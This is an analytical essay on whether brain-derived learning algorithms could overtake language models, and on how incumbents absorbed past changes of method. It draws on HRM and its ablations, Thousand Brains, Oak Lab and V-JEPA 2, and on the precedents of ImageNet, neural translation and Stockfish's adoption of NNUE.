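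Learning from reward is also the case most relevant to brain-like AI, because it is at the core of the system Byrnes expects. Language-model companies added it without starting over. Byrnes would reply that they have used it to tune an imitator. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, supports that description, saying that today's varied methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. So the companies have absorbed learning from reward as an addition to text prediction, and nobody has shown that they could absorb a method that doesn't use text prediction.

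**Long-context methods.** A transformer stores information about every token in its context, and this soon fills a chip's memory. In 2019 researchers found a way for parts of the attention mechanism to share what they store, which saved memory but made models worse. Later versions recovered most of the lost performance. A technique called YaRN adjusts attention layers trained on short texts so that they need far less additional training to handle long ones. Byrnes thinks these methods are very important but can't say how large their effect is.

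**State-space and recurrent hybrids.** Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times longer needs about 100 times as many comparisons. A state-space layer, like an LSTM, updates a fixed-size summary as it reads, so ten times the text takes only ten times the computation. Both lose details because the summary can't grow, so hybrid models keep some attention layers for exact recall. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. The same year, researchers converted trained transformers into hybrids by using the attention weights to initialize the new recurrent layers. This took much less training than building hybrids from scratch.

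Recurrence, the main idea of the LSTM, has returned as a component of the kind of model that displaced the LSTM. Even if brain-derived algorithms lose as complete systems, they might likewise become components of language models, for instance as a memory layer that keeps learning during use.

The switch to transformers is harder to classify. It made trained LSTMs obsolete, but developers kept the text, the chips and the task of predicting the next token. Losing the weights also matters less if a company replaces them often. The pretraining error of Anthropic's best released model fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 with Fable 5.2 later that year, which suggests that the company renews its pretrained models within months. A new architecture that made all current weights useless might set such a company back by one generation of models, and distillation could pass on much of what the old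 models had learned.

Data is the more important test. Any network that learns by imitating text can use what the language-model companies have collected, including the problems and expert answers they paid for, but a method that learns mainly from its own experience can use much less of it.

### Ideas lying around

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI methods as a family tree. Neural networks are at the root, and multi-layer perceptrons, deep learning, transformers, chatbots and reasoning models branch off one after another. All of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor. Alexander asks how far back the common ancestor of chatbots and AGI would be. He expects AGI to be a neural network, since the brain is one, and probably to use deep learning, which seems to him a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer.

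The tree roughly shows which assets a successor could keep. A descendant of the transformer would probably keep all four. A descendant of deep learning that wasn't a language model, such as the world models LeCun wants to build, could keep the chips and much of the software but might need video instead of text. A method that branched off at the multi-layer perceptron might keep only the chips.

Alexander expects any stall in language models to be short. The leading companies would spend a few months trying proposals they "already have lying around", and scaling would then resume where it had stopped. He therefore thinks forecasters who extrapolate today's progress could be roughly right about when AGI arrives even if they are wrong about language models.

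The hybrids support his view, since recurrence and reinforcement learning had both been available for years before developers brought them back. But a few months may be too short to test the candidates. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea whose benefit depends on scale can look modest in a small experiment, and that some ideas might even do harm at small scale and help only at large scale. A stalled company might then need an expensive run for each serious candidate. The Chinchilla correction took two years to find, though it changed only how developers divided a budget, and Byrnes attributes the delay partly to the cost of the large runs that revealed the mistake.

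This would favour large companies over outsiders. If the benefit of the best new idea appears only at 10²⁴ operations, a small laboratory could have the idea for years without knowing its value. Evidence from pretraining suggests that the developers with the most computation have gained the most from new algorithms.

Byrnes expects the opposite kind of idea, a method that needs little data or computation. The new system would then have no reason to start from where language models stopped, because it would not need their weights or a giant training run. His figures imply that training would take 2 × 10²² operations, so 10²⁶ operations would be enough for 5,000 complete training runs. A small laboratory with the right algorithm could compete with a company with a thousand times more chips.

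That would destroy most of the incumbents' advantage, but their assets would keep some value. People learn to speak without predicting trillions of tokens, but they still learn chemistry from books. A brain-like system could likewise read everything the companies have collected. Spare chips would let a large company test more versions of the algorithm and run more copies of the finished system. Once the method was public, incumbents could catch up quickly for the same reason that a small laboratory could reach general intelligence first. With these assets, they might get a large share of the benefits even if they weren't first.

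The history of algorithmic efficiency gives little reason to expect a method that needs almost no computation, since the most valuable inventions so far have been those that made better use of more computation. But all of those inventions were ways of training networks to predict text. Byrnes's evidence comes from the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns from far fewer words than a language model does. The efficiency studies make his kind of successor look unusual, though they can't rule it out.

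### If the winner is a hybrid

Suppose the first AGI is a transformer with a memory module whose learning rule came from research on the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. It would use existing text, chips and software, and most of its weights would come from ordinary pretraining. By all four criteria, language models would have absorbed the idea. But if the system could do a full range of jobs only because of the new module, defenders of the head-start argument would have been wrong that further improvement of the same general kind was enough to reach AGI.

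Suppose the first AGI is a brain-like learner that sets its own goals, plans, and consults a language model as a person consults a reference library. It would also reuse a trained language model, but the part that learns and decides would be new. The four criteria therefore need a further test, which is to remove each part in turn. If the system could still learn a new trade without its language model, only more slowly, Byrnes would have been right about what general intelligence needs. If it could do almost nothing, the language model would have been providing more than reference material.

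Such combinations are plausible. The chess program Stockfish kept its own search and added a neural network to judge positions. Greenblatt objects to Byrnes that developers could add imitation to almost any new method. This also makes a combination likely, because a company that already has a strong language model would have little reason to leave it out.

Two people who expect the same future can make opposite forecasts if they classify hybrids differently. Suppose both expect AGI and give a 40% chance that language models get there without a brain-derived method, 35% that a brain-derived method gets there alone, and 25% that a hybrid does. Counting hybrids as language models gives language models a 65% chance of being first, while counting them as brain-derived gives brain-derived AI a 60% chance.

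Defenders of language models have an incentive to count every system that contains a pretrained transformer as a language model. They would then lose only to a system without one, which makes their claim safer but less informative. Byrnes has the opposite temptation, to credit the brain whenever a successful addition to a language model resembles something neurons do. For a fair bet, the two sides would have to name the decisive ability in advance, such as learning an unfamiliar job over six months, and then test whether the system could still do it after engineers replaced the brain-derived part with the best ordinary alternative.

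## The record of brain-derived algorithms

A brain-derived method has to pass three stages before it can compete with language models. Discovery means finding a learning algorithm that matches how the brain learns. Validation means showing that the algorithm works on serious problems and that the brain-derived part is responsible. Scaling means making it large enough for a wide range of cognitive work. Several programmes have built working systems, but the best-known one lost most of its claim to be brain-derived during validation.

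### The case from the cortex

Byrnes's main evidence that there is an algorithm to discover is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. *Foom & Doom 1* treats the whole cortex as one more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Existing simulations of the cortex are toy models, but he argues that a correct and complete theory of it would let somebody build a simulation that sees, talks, reasons and runs companies.

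An experiment on ferrets supports the claim of uniformity. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported redirecting nerve fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals learned to use the rewired area to respond to light, although it was less orderly than normal visual cortex.

The size of the genome supports the claim that the algorithm is fairly simple. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds about 775 megabytes. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay by the software research company Galois, puts the number of connections in the cortex at more than 1.5 × 10¹⁴. That is about 24,000 connections for every bit in the genome, so genes can't specify an adult's connections one by one, only how to grow a brain and how it should learn.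 People and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters, or about 9 megabytes, and many of those differences have nothing to do with the brain.

Byrnes also points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same. A commenter replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which small neural networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world developed symbols with consistent meanings. But those networks learned from success at a shared task instead of imitating text, so they were closer to Byrnes's kind of AI than to a language model.

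### What a small genome leaves out

A small genome limits the length of the brain's recipe, but even a short recipe can be hard to find, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible recipes only one kilobyte long. The recipe may also be longer than the genome, since the genome works only inside a living cell. One commenter suggested that other machinery in the body builds parts of the algorithm as the brain grows, much as a short program can use a large software library.

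The cortex may also be less uniform than it looks. According to Galois, researchers have identified 50 types of interneuron (cells that mostly connect to their neighbours) in one region of the visual cortex. A single neuron can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is active, which a single unit in an ordinary artificial network can't do. Several systems below the cortex also contribute to complex thought. Galois argues that neuroscientists know much about individual cells and about which regions serve which functions, but lack theories of the level in between, where circuits would process language or perform complex reasoning. The 100,000 papers that Byrnes expects researchers to draw on may be least helpful at that level.

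In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) challenges the idea that a human brain is an enlarged version of an animal's. He sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) and attributes each to a different whole-brain architecture. Human neurons have fewer ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals, than predicted by a rule that holds in nine of ten mammal species. Wack thinks this frees energy for long-distance wiring. His article doesn't test the proposal experimentally. If he is right, the few genetic differences between people and chimpanzees include some that change the brain's architecture, and researchers who worked out a mouse's cortex couldn't get human intelligence just by scaling it up.

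### Whether deep learning already found it

Another objection accepts that the cortex has a simple algorithm but says it has already been discovered. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, has written that machine-learning models have already cracked many of the secrets of the cortex. Networks trained on photographs provide some evidence for this, since they develop units that detect edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

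Millidge has also worked on predictive coding, a leading theory of how the cortex learns. In this theory each layer of cells predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the errors travel upwards. The cells adjust their activity until the errors are as small as possible, and then each connection changes in proportion to

error at the receiving cell × activity of the sending cell

Predictive coding adjusts each connection using two quantities available at that connection. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. In 2020 Millidge and two colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, predictive coding approximates backpropagation on almost any network. If the cortex learns this way, copying it might give researchers a slower version of what they already have. In a 2024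 comparison, predictive coding matched backpropagation on small image-recognition networks but fell behind as the networks got deeper. A year later researchers used it to train networks of more than 100 layers, though still on simple images.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses backpropagation. Wack describes the brain as generating and transmitting backpropagated feedback. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thousand-Brains Systems* that attempts to find backpropagation in the brain conflict with several facts of neurobiology. They build instead on a rule that strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

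One of Byrnes's commenters, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures under the cortex that help select actions), thought that the cortex, roughly like a transformer, builds a large predictive model. On this view, language models mainly lack counterparts to the areas below the cortex, and AGI would be a language model with those parts added. The brain would still prove that general intelligence is possible, but it would suggest that language models will absorb brain-derived algorithms rather than be replaced by AI built from them. It remains to be explained, on this view, why children need so few words to learn language and why people keep learning after childhood.

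Another commenter pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV and Mamba, match it without clearly beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. But those designs also learn to predict text by backpropagation, which may be why none of them clearly does better. Byrnes's argument depends on a method that learns from something different, and comparing text predictors can't test such a method.

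### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-tested brain-inspired system of recent years is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. It has two small transformer modules that run repeatedly on the same problem. Let x be the problem, z_L the state of the fast module and z_H the state of the slow one. The fast module updates several times,

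z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

and then the slow one updates once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

After a few such cycles, the model produces an answer. An outer loop can feed the model's state back in for another attempt, up to 16 times, and training corrects the answer after every attempt.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used neuroscience to justify this design. Higher brain areas combine information over longer periods than lower ones do, slow brain rhythms (4–8 cycles a second) coexist with fast ones (30–100), and feedback connections refine the brain's first impressions. They also backpropagated only through the last update of each module, arguing that the brain is unlikely to store the full history of a thought to learn from it.

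The model had 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 examples, without pretraining on text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. It also found the best routes through mazes on which language models scored zero.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* roughly confirmed the score, with 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it, gave a score within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, and HRM's small advantage may have come from using more computation. The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during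 training. A model trained with it scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even with only one pass at test time.

ARC Prize also found that HRM's input didn't include a puzzle's worked examples when it answered. HRM received the puzzle's identification number and had to apply the rule it had learned for that number in training, so it couldn't be used on new puzzles. When trained only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, HRM still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. It was therefore mostly learning each puzzle separately and gaining little skill that carried over to others.

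In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the biological reasoning and built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She replaced HRM's two modules with one two-layer network and interpreted the two states as a draft answer and working notes. With 7 million weights, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More* won first prize for papers in the contest that Chollet and colleagues describe. She also added features of HRM back to TRM and measured the effect on very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles.

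| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM trained only through the last updates | 56.5% |

Both restored features had been justified by arguments about how the brain works, and both made the model worse. The training shortcut accounted for almost all the difference between the two systems.

Later studies found no clear role for the hierarchy either. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with looped transformers that have only one state, and one of these transformers solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. They also overwrote each of HRM's states during a run to see which one held the solution. In Sudoku it was the slow state. In mazes the fast state held most of the unfinished route, and replacing it from the fourth step onwards with the fast state from another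 maze destroyed 43–56% of valid paths. If the slow state planned and the fast state worked out the details, we would not expect their roles to change between tasks like this. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that error tends to drop suddenly on individual puzzles, although the average over many puzzles falls smoothly with each loop. The sudden drops look more like guessing until something fits.

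Byrnes's side could fairly reply that looping is also a feature of the brain, and that Wang and colleagues had listed it among their three principles. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that attribute HRM's gains largely to recurrence. But AI researchers already had looped transformers and hadn't needed neuroscience to find them. The experiments validated a useful way to refine an answer, but they gave little support to the parts modelled specifically on the brain.

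### From puzzles to text

Sapient has since taken the design to the scaling stage. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a billion weights, trained in under two days on 16 chips for about $1,500. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 84.5% on school mathematics problems. These scores are competitive with those of open models two to seven times its size, which took 96 to 432 times as much computation to train.

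Most of the saving came from two changes that were not brain-inspired. An ordinary transformer with the same computing budget scored 40.6% on MMLU. Training it on questions and answers, and counting only its errors on the answers, raised this to 47.7%. Letting it read the whole question at once, instead of only from left to right, raised it to 53.2%. Any language-model company could adopt both changes without altering its architecture. Switching to HRM added the last 7.6 points, and an ordinary transformer with three billion weights got within about 4 points of HRM on the same budget. Some of the training text was synthetic, and the cost of HRM-Text doesn't include the computation that went into the models that wrote that text.

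The remaining gain may be real. At a billion weights, a version with one shared module, as in TRM, trained unstably and did worse, so separate modules may help larger models even though they hurt in Sudoku. But Sapient ran these comparisons on its own design, and *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) found no consistent gain from the full TRM design on small algorithmic tasks when it had to produce its output one token at a time.

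Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes the released model as a starting point for further training. The model handles at most 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, and was weak at programming because its training data contained no code. In early outside experiments, training on about a billion tokens of code raised its coding scores from low single digits to around 40–50. HRM-Text is also a language model that learns to predict text, runs on the usual chips and gets new skills from new data, so its success would be a case of absorption.

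### Closer copies of the brain

The Thousand Brains Project, led by the inventor and neuroscience theorist Jeff Hawkins, stays closer to biology. It starts from Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that evolution built mammalian intelligence by repeating one unit, the cortical column. Hawkins thinks every column learns complete models of objects by tracking its sensor's location as the sensor moves over them.

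The project tests this idea on household objects with its software, Monty. A module senses only a small patch of surface at a time, by touch or sight, and keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is sensing, where on the object it is and how the object is turned. If it finds a curved surface, moves a few centimetres and meets a handle, it can rule out cans but not mugs. It can also choose its next movement to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and several modules can vote to reach an answer sooner. Learning a new object changes only a few connections, so Monty can add objects without losing old ones.

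Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty learns quickly, recognises objects in unfamiliar positions, and compares well with deep learning on continual learning, the ability Byrnes thinks language models will always lack. But forgetting is easier to avoid when the things learned are separate objects, because a model of a mug rarely has to change when a hammer is added. Concepts in mathematics or law depend on each other. Hawkins's theory holds that the cortex represents these concepts in the same way as cups, but the work on Monty hasn't tested this. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation, 19 years after Hawkins founded Numenta, the company the project grew out of.

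Researchers at Graz University of Technology and other institutions designed a system inspired by the hippocampus. It maps how situations relate to each other, randomly simulates possible futures on that map, and builds plans from reusable pieces. According to the Chinese news report *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* (刘, 2026), it can adapt to new circumstances without retraining and uses far less energy than conventional networks. The team tested it on finding routes in two dimensions, locating itself in abstract spaces, and assembling block structures. The researchers see uses in low-power robots and do not intend the system to replace language models.

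Spiking networks communicate in brief pulses, as real neurons do, which could save energy because a neuron that isn't firing needs little computation. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes Spaun as the largest functional model of the brain. The 2012 version of Spaun had 2.5 million simulated neurons and could perform eight tasks, such as remembering a list of digits and writing it out with a simulated arm. But its designers calculated most of its connections in advance, so it shows much more about how a brain might carry out those tasks than about how a brain could learn them.

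The largest spiking networks have been built from language models. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They started with a trained Qwen model and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens of text. SpikingBrain is good evidence that spiking can work at scale, but most of its knowledge came from conventional pretraining.

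### What the wiring maps have yielded

When Galois wrote, scientists had completely mapped the nervous system of only one animal, a worm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. The following April another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

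The maps have helped researchers predict what circuits do. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues gave an artificial network the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its units responded much as the real cells had in 26 earlier studies. The mouse data also support the wiring rule that neurons responding to similar images tend to connect to each other.

Neither map has produced a learning algorithm that competes with backpropagation. Lappalainen and colleagues needed backpropagation to find the connection strengths that the wiring didn't specify. A map shows the connections at one moment, while a learning rule describes how they change. It would be just as hard to work out how a language model was trained from its finished weights alone. To find the cortex's rule, researchers probably need to record activity and the strengths of the same connections before and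 after an animal learns something, and they can't yet do that across a whole circuit.

### Oak Lab and AMI Labs

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's model of it is always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm.

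The published evidence for that algorithm concerns a different fault, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on new tasks could fall from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers. Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning. The algorithm keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer. At every step it resets a tiny fraction of a layer's units, the least useful ones, to random values, and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't disturb the rest. If the fraction is 0.001% in a layer of 1,000 units, one unit is reset every 100 steps.

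That result is important for any system that has to learn for years, but a network that remains able to learn can still forget. Resetting units that look useless now could even erase a skill the agent will need again later. Oak Lab would have to show that its agent keeps old skills while it adds new ones, and that each new skill makes the next one easier to learn.

Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Reading that many one-byte weights from today's fast memory takes about 30 joules, so 20 watts is only enough to read them all once every second and a half, with no power left for calculation. The mind would have to leave most of its weights unused most of the time, as the brain probably does, or run on new hardware.

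LeCun, who is building world models at AMI Labs, grants that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, as Dina reported. His alternative is to hide part of a video and train a network to predict an abstract summary of the missing part. The network doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

The clearest published demonstration comes from his former employer, Meta, which released V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The model was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm used it to predict the results of possible movements and choose the best one. The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65–80% of the time. The network was a transformer that ran on ordinary AI chips, so incumbents could adopt the method easily. AMI still has to extend the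 method from a few seconds of movement to long plans, and from objects to the abstract problems that make up most cognitive work.

### How far each programme has got

| Programme | Stage reached | What the next stage requires |
|---|---|---|
| HRM and HRM-Text | Early scaling, with little of the gain traced to the brain | Independent tests showing that the two modules still help in much larger models |
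| Thousand Brains Project | Early validation | Learning objects made of parts, then abstract concepts that depend on each other |
| Graz planning model | Early validation | Planning for a real robot in surroundings its designers didn't choose |
| Predictive coding | Validation on small tasks | An advantage over backpropagation, not just equal results |
| Spiking networks | Scaling, by converting language models | Learning at that size without a conventional model to start from |
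| Fly and mouse wiring maps | Before discovery | Measurements of how connections change during learning |
| Oak Lab | Validation of one component | An agent that keeps old skills and builds on them |
| AMI Labs | Validation in robotics, from work at Meta | Longer plans and abstract reasoning |

No programme has reached what Byrnes means by discovery, a learning rule that explains how the cortex can pick up almost any skill.

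### What the record would look like just before success

Byrnes expects this kind of record because he thinks the new method will look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. If he is right, toy simulations in 2026 are compatible with both success in 2030 and no success this century.

Suppose someone initially gives brain-derived AI a 20% chance of succeeding within ten years. If progress were gradual, a record as poor as today's might be 30% likely if success were that close and 90% likely if it weren't. The record should then lower the estimate to about 8%. If the core idea works only when it is complete, the poor record is equally likely whether or not success is close, and the estimate stays at 20%. Someone who gives gradual progress and the all-or-nothing view equal weight should end up at about 15%.

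If this reply is right, the record doesn't count against Byrnes's forecast, but it can't support the forecast either, because every unsuccessful theory of the cortex has produced toy simulations too. The length of the search is slightly better evidence than the quality of what people have built, because a long search counts against the discovery being easy even if partial versions do nothing. But for most of that time, researchers lacked cheap computing, detailed wiring maps and AI that could help with research.

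We also have some reason to doubt that the core is all-or-nothing. A mouse has a six-layered cortex, no language and a brain less than a thousandth the size of ours, yet it can learn its way around a building and remember which parts are dangerous. If researchers found the cortex's algorithm, a small version should let a robot or a simulated animal do the same. Byrnes himself allows that an early version of the new method might make money in robotics. If a machine learned dozens of unrelated skills from a few attempts at each, without forgetting any, that partial success should raise the estimate long before the method could read or write.

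## Earlier changes of method within AI

In 2011 most vision researchers saw neural networks as an old idea that worked only on small problems, much as many AI researchers now see simulations of the cortex. Within two years nearly all of them had switched to neural networks. Translation researchers made a similar switch a few years later. In chess, the established approach remained in use because its developers adopted the main idea of the newer one.

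### Image recognition

Programs that recognised objects in photographs used to rely on features that experts designed by hand, such as summaries of edges and textures. Neural networks learn their own features, and LeCun had made them work on small images by the end of the 1980s. At one point his software read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But it failed on larger images, and researchers turned to other methods. In 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks.

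The ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010, gave all entrants the same 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. Programs using hand-designed features won with an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, and got 15.3%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) notes that the Toronto team used extra training images for that result and got 16.4% without them. If the older methods had kept improving at their 2011 rate, they would have taken about four more years to reach 16.4%, but they did not improve in 2012.

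AlexNet was much like LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in one of his from 1998. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training took five or six days on two gaming graphics chips. Fei-Fei Li had collected the training photographs without neural networks in mind. Her team had calculated that labelling them with student help would take more than 18 years, but workers hired online did it in two.

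The vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep networks. By 2015 the winning entry's error rate was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained person. The hand-designed features became mostly useless, but the photographs, labels and contest remained useful.

### Machine translation

Phrase-based translation became the dominant method soon after its introduction in 2003. It broke a sentence into short sequences of words, looked each one up in a table learned from translated documents, and searched for the most plausible combination. Researchers had tried translating with a neural network as early as 1987, using a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words, according to a timeline in Sennrich's *NMT*.

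Before neural networks replaced phrase-based translation systems, engineers used small networks within those systems to rescore candidate phrases. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that this improved the results but left the weaknesses of the phrase-based core in place. Fully neural systems appeared in 2013. The table gives English-to-German BLEU scores on one test text, taken from Sennrich (2016), *Neural Machine Translation*. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The University of Montreal built the 2015 neural system and the University of Edinburgh built the others.

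| Year | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 24.7 |

The older method gained 1.2 points in three years, while neural translation gained 5.8 in one. Part of the neural gain came from training data that was easy to produce. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) used machine translation to turn ordinary text in the target language back into the source language, which gave them extra sentence pairs for training. Human judges ranked their systems first or joint first in seven of eight translation directions, among systems that used only the contest's data.

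Google adopted the method that autumn. Wu and colleagues found that their neural system made 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one on a test of isolated, simple sentences. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) compared the two methods on United Nations documents, and the neural one did at least as well in 29 of 30 translation directions after about eight days of initial training on a gaming chip.

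When Google changed its method of translation, it discarded its phrase tables but kept its translated documents, data centres and users. The companies that now build language models could survive a change of method in the same way.

### Chess

Stockfish was among the strongest chess engines in 2017. It looked many moves ahead and judged the resulting positions with rules that experts had written. That December, DeepMind announced that its self-taught program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions. The same design learned Go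 and shogi (Japanese chess), and *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

Volunteers then built an open version of AlphaZero called Leela Chess Zero. It alternated with Stockfish as the top engine, and in 2020 it beat Stockfish 52.5 to 47.5 in a championship final, according to its team's blog.

That August the Stockfish developers kept their search and added a small neural network to judge positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they took the idea from shogi programs. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the software can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it, and the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish now searched about half as many positions a second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but it gained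 more than 80 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. It had previously been gaining about 80 points a year. A player with an 80-point advantage should score about 61% of the points against the weaker player.

The developers later trained the network on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and Stockfish pulled ahead of its rival. *SF wiki exploration* notes that in August 2023 they deleted the hand-written rules, which were by then about 250 points weaker.

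This is the most encouraging precedent for language-model companies, because the incumbent caught up partly by learning from the challenger's output. But judging a chess position is a fixed skill, which copying reproduces well. Byrnes objects to language models because copying a learner doesn't reproduce its ability to keep learning.

### What the challengers had in common

| | Image recognition | Translation | Chess |
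|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's lead | Won the first two ImageNet contests | Dominant for over a decade | Dominant for decades |
| Challenger's early version | 1989, small images | 1987, a few dozen words | 1992, self-taught backgammon |
| Result that turned opinion | ImageNet, 2012 | The 2016 translation contest | AlphaZero's match, 2017 |
| Time to dominance | One to two years | About a year | Absorbed within three years |
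| What survived | Photographs and contest | Translated text and tests | Search and volunteers |

In all three cases, the basic idea was more than 20 years old when it overtook the incumbent. The cases are therefore good evidence that a known method can overtake an incumbent quickly, but poor evidence about how long it takes to discover one. They suggest that the two years allowed for scaling in the earlier worked example are reasonable. Byrnes's side might answer that the right theory of the cortex could already be in a neglected paper. But LeCun's neglected method was already reading bank cheques in the 1990s, and no theory of the cortex has a comparable product.

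AlexNet's design also came partly from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges, and other cells that seem to combine their signals. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network about 20 years later, and LeCun trained a similar network with backpropagation. This is probably the greatest success that brain-derived ideas have had in AI. But only the wiring came from the brain. The learning rule, which is the part Byrnes is looking for in the brain, came from calculus.

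Each challenger won after cheap chips and large datasets had become available. If Byrnes is right about how little computation a brain needs, the chips for his method already exist. AlexNet is the best precedent for a few people with gaming hardware beating a whole field. It is less certain that the right data exist, because a brain-like system would learn mainly from its own experience and would need a rich enough environment to learn in. Video games and robot simulators might be enough, but nobody can know before the algorithm exists.

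Hinton's team also had a respected test available. A sceptical vision researcher had told Hinton that the field would believe only results on the real-world photographs it already used, and ImageNet gave the team a chance to produce them. Brain-derived algorithms have no equivalent test. ARC-AGI-3 might have served as one until language models mastered it in 2026, and no standard test measures learning over months. Supporters of a brain-derived algorithm may have to win over sceptics without a test that both sides accept.

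The history also counts against Byrnes's expectation that the new method will look unimpressive until it is almost complete. Neural networks read cheques, improved phrase-based translators and played good backgammon long before they became the dominant method in those fields. Most experts overlooked these signs, but someone looking for them could have found them.

### Whether existing chips could hold back a better method

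A better method might also exist and still lose. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost is neural networks, whose central operation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors spend too much time moving those numbers to and from memory, but graphics chips, designed for video games, do such multiplications well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

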